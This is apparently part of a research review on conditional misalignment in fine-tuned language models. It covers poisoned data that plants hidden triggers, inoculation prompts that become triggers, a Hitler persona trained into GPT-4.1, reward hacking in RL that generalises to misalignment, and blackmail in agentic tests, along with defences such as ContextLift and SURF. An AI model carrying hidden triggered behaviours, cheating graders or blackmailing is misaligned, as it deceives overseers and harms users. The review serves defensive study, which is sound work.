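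The type of clean data also matters, as the model predicts. In the reward-hacking experiment, the misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt was 15.7% with clean examples of similar tasks, 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with mathematics problems. When the researchers removed the names from both kinds of number list, the German answers disappeared.

The regression doesn't explain everything. Another model, Gemma 3 4B, learned the German habit from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean data. The result also depends on the optimizer. When trained on the bird-name data with plain SGD, Qwen3-8B used its 19th-century persona in 8.8% of answers to Michael and 10.1% of answers to others, so the behaviour was not conditional. With AdamW, a common variant of Adam, the rates were 16.0% to 80.5% for Michael and at most 5.0% for others.

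Slow learning of the trigger may be part of the reason. When the regression has no penalty, equal amounts of the two kinds of data, and a task feature 5.5 times as strong as the trigger, plain gradient descent reduces error about 120 times more slowly in one direction than in the other. Moving the trait from the task to the trigger depends mostly on the slow direction. Adam could speed this up because it scales each parameter separately, and Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that their SGD runs may have been too short.

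Homeopathic learning also requires poisoned data that is too weak to teach the behaviour by itself. Clarke and colleagues found no case of it with risky financial advice, which made Qwen3-8B misaligned straight away. When nothing in the system prompt marked the bad examples, adding 30,000 clean examples reduced misaligned answers from 19–25% to 3–6%. When an inoculation prompt marked the bad examples, the rate was similarly low in tests without the prompt but about 50% in tests with it.

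Developers who check datasets separately can miss this effect. A model trained on one dataset alone can pass every test, but training on a larger mixture that includes the same dataset can still produce a hidden behaviour.

### Safety examples that share the context of the bad data

The regression also suggests a remedy, which is to add examples that contain the trigger but have an output of 0. No pair of weights then fits all the data. If the three kinds of example count equally, the best fit gives the trigger an effect of one third. A neural network can fit the data better by responding only when the trigger and the task appear together, which would confine the bad behaviour to the task where it was learned.

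Mai and Kaczér tested this idea on Qwen2.5-7B. They used three sets of 5,400 examples with bad advice on security, law or medicine, and added 20% as many safety examples. Their method, ContextLift, picks random prompts from the fine-tuning data, takes the opening sentences in which a user describes a situation, and attaches them to ordinary safety examples without changing the request or the good answer. These altered copies replace half of the safety examples, so the total amount of training is unchanged.

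The table shows misaligned answers to general questions that followed a sentence about the user's situation in the trained subject.

| Safety examples added | Security | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Generic | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half with sentences from everyday chat | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half with sentences from the fine-tuning data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

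Without the extra sentence, generic safety examples had reduced misalignment from 34–38% to 2–6%. These results qualify Kaczér and colleagues' favourable findings on mixing, which came from general questions without such cues.

Using sentences from everyday chat closed about three quarters of the gap between duplicating the safety examples and using ContextLift. Much of the benefit therefore came from showing the model that a description of someone's situation can come before a good answer, whatever the subject. The corrective examples had to match more closely for context confusion, where Bakman and colleagues found that misalignment stayed mostly in the domain of the training data.

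ContextLift left the narrow behaviour intact, as the experiment intended, and the models still gave bad advice in about 93% to 99% of cases when asked about the trained subject. A developer who knew the data was bad would remove it. The method is most useful when nobody knows the data is bad, because it needs no labels and caused little or no loss of performance on four harmless tasks. It can protect only against cues that appear in users' prompts, and Mai and Kaczér tested only one model, with cues from the same subjects as the added sentences.

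### Uneven formats in ordinary training data

A model can learn a trigger that nobody planted. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, point out that developers assemble post-training data from separate datasets, each with its own purpose and its own habits of wording or format. A model can learn to use those habits as signals for how to behave. Shuffling the datasets together does not prevent this, because each example keeps the wording or format of its source.

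Murray and colleagues traced several such signals in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, 85% of them in one coding dataset, and Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with unrequested code. Another dataset includes about 250 questions that credit an invention to the wrong person, with answers that correct the mistake. The finished model also rejects the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Claude Haiku 4.5 made a similar error when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, replying that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13.

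These failures are mostly harmless, but they resemble conditional misalignment. In each case, a surface feature triggers a behaviour that is right only in some settings. Reinforcement learning didn't reliably remove such associations. One of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets often pairs formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting format, with answers that call a software tool the model doesn't have. Adding LaTeX to other problems made the final model call the tool 50% more often and lowered its accuracy, even after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

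Murray and colleagues then retrained models with different amounts of the invention data. Removing the questions with false premises reduced the wrongful denials, as did adding questions with true premises and correct answers. Adding these questions is the same in principle as ContextLift, because both pair the suspicious feature with the opposite behaviour.

They also built SURF, a tool that finds these failures without access to a model's training data. It combines prompt features such as tone, subject and format, scores the model's answers against a description of the failure, and searches further among the combinations that scored worst. It found inappropriate behaviour in every model they tested. Because SURF is designed to find bad cases, its results do not show how often users would meet them. A similar search could help find cues that a fixed set of test questions misses.

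### Chat-based safety training and agentic tasks

Whether a model is chatting or acting as an agent can become a cue that affects how well it behaves. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and become misaligned more broadly. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests.

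The underlying effect may depend heavily on the model. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the reward-hacking part of the study with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Many of the models learned to cheat, but broader misalignment varied greatly between tests. One version of Olmo 3 behaved badly in 65% of runs on a test about framing a colleague but in 2.5% on standard open questions.

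MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with inoculation prompting, which reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in their reinforcement learning runs. They told the model that exploiting the grader was acceptable, so cheating no longer implied disobedience or bad character.

However, an inoculation prompt can become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. On prompts in the same format as the small set, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Most models trained with an inoculation prompt made this claim in at most 1% of answers without the prompt, but in nearly all answers with it. Some instructions that meant the opposite, such as one never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the persona back.

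Anthropic found another remedy for the gap in behavior between chat and agentic work. It added tool descriptions to its chat-based reinforcement learning environments for harmlessness and varied the system prompts, but left the users' requests unchanged. The tools were not useful for those requests, yet Anthropic reports that training in the new environments substantially reduced agentic misalignment. One explanation is that good conduct now also appeared in prompts with tools.

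Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in its agentic tests, but misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The "difficult advice" conversations achieved a similar improvement with 3 million tokens, although they contained no agentic tasks, and the model trained on them did better on a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never used blackmail in the tests, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

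### How much mixing still helps

Mixing can still be useful. In Mai and Kaczér's experiments, generic safety examples reduced misalignment even on prompts with a cue, from 69.5% to 41.9% in the legal case. Dubiński and colleagues also think the methods they tested may still be worth using, as long as developers do not treat a clean result on standard tests as proof of alignment.

Training a model on data it wrote itself can narrow the gap. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When another model had written the answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of general questions under that prompt. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and other system prompts no longer caused any misalignment. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

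Including written reasoning in the training answers also helped. For DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% with the reasoning deleted. These fine-tuning experiments only approximate reinforcement learning, where both conditions are common, so conditional misalignment may be weaker there.

Good behaviour can also spread beyond the context in which it was trained. In the reinforcement learning experiment with 5% trait data, trait data from health conversations alone made a model cheat less at coding.

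The benefit of mixing depends on how often users' prompts resemble the bad data. In the legal experiment, adding generic safety examples reduced misalignment on prompts without the cue from 37.7% to 2.9%. If 1% of prompts contained the cue, the overall rate would fall from 38.0% to 3.3%, nearly as much as a standard test would suggest. If all of an assistant's users described legal problems, the rate would fall only from 69.5% to 41.9%.
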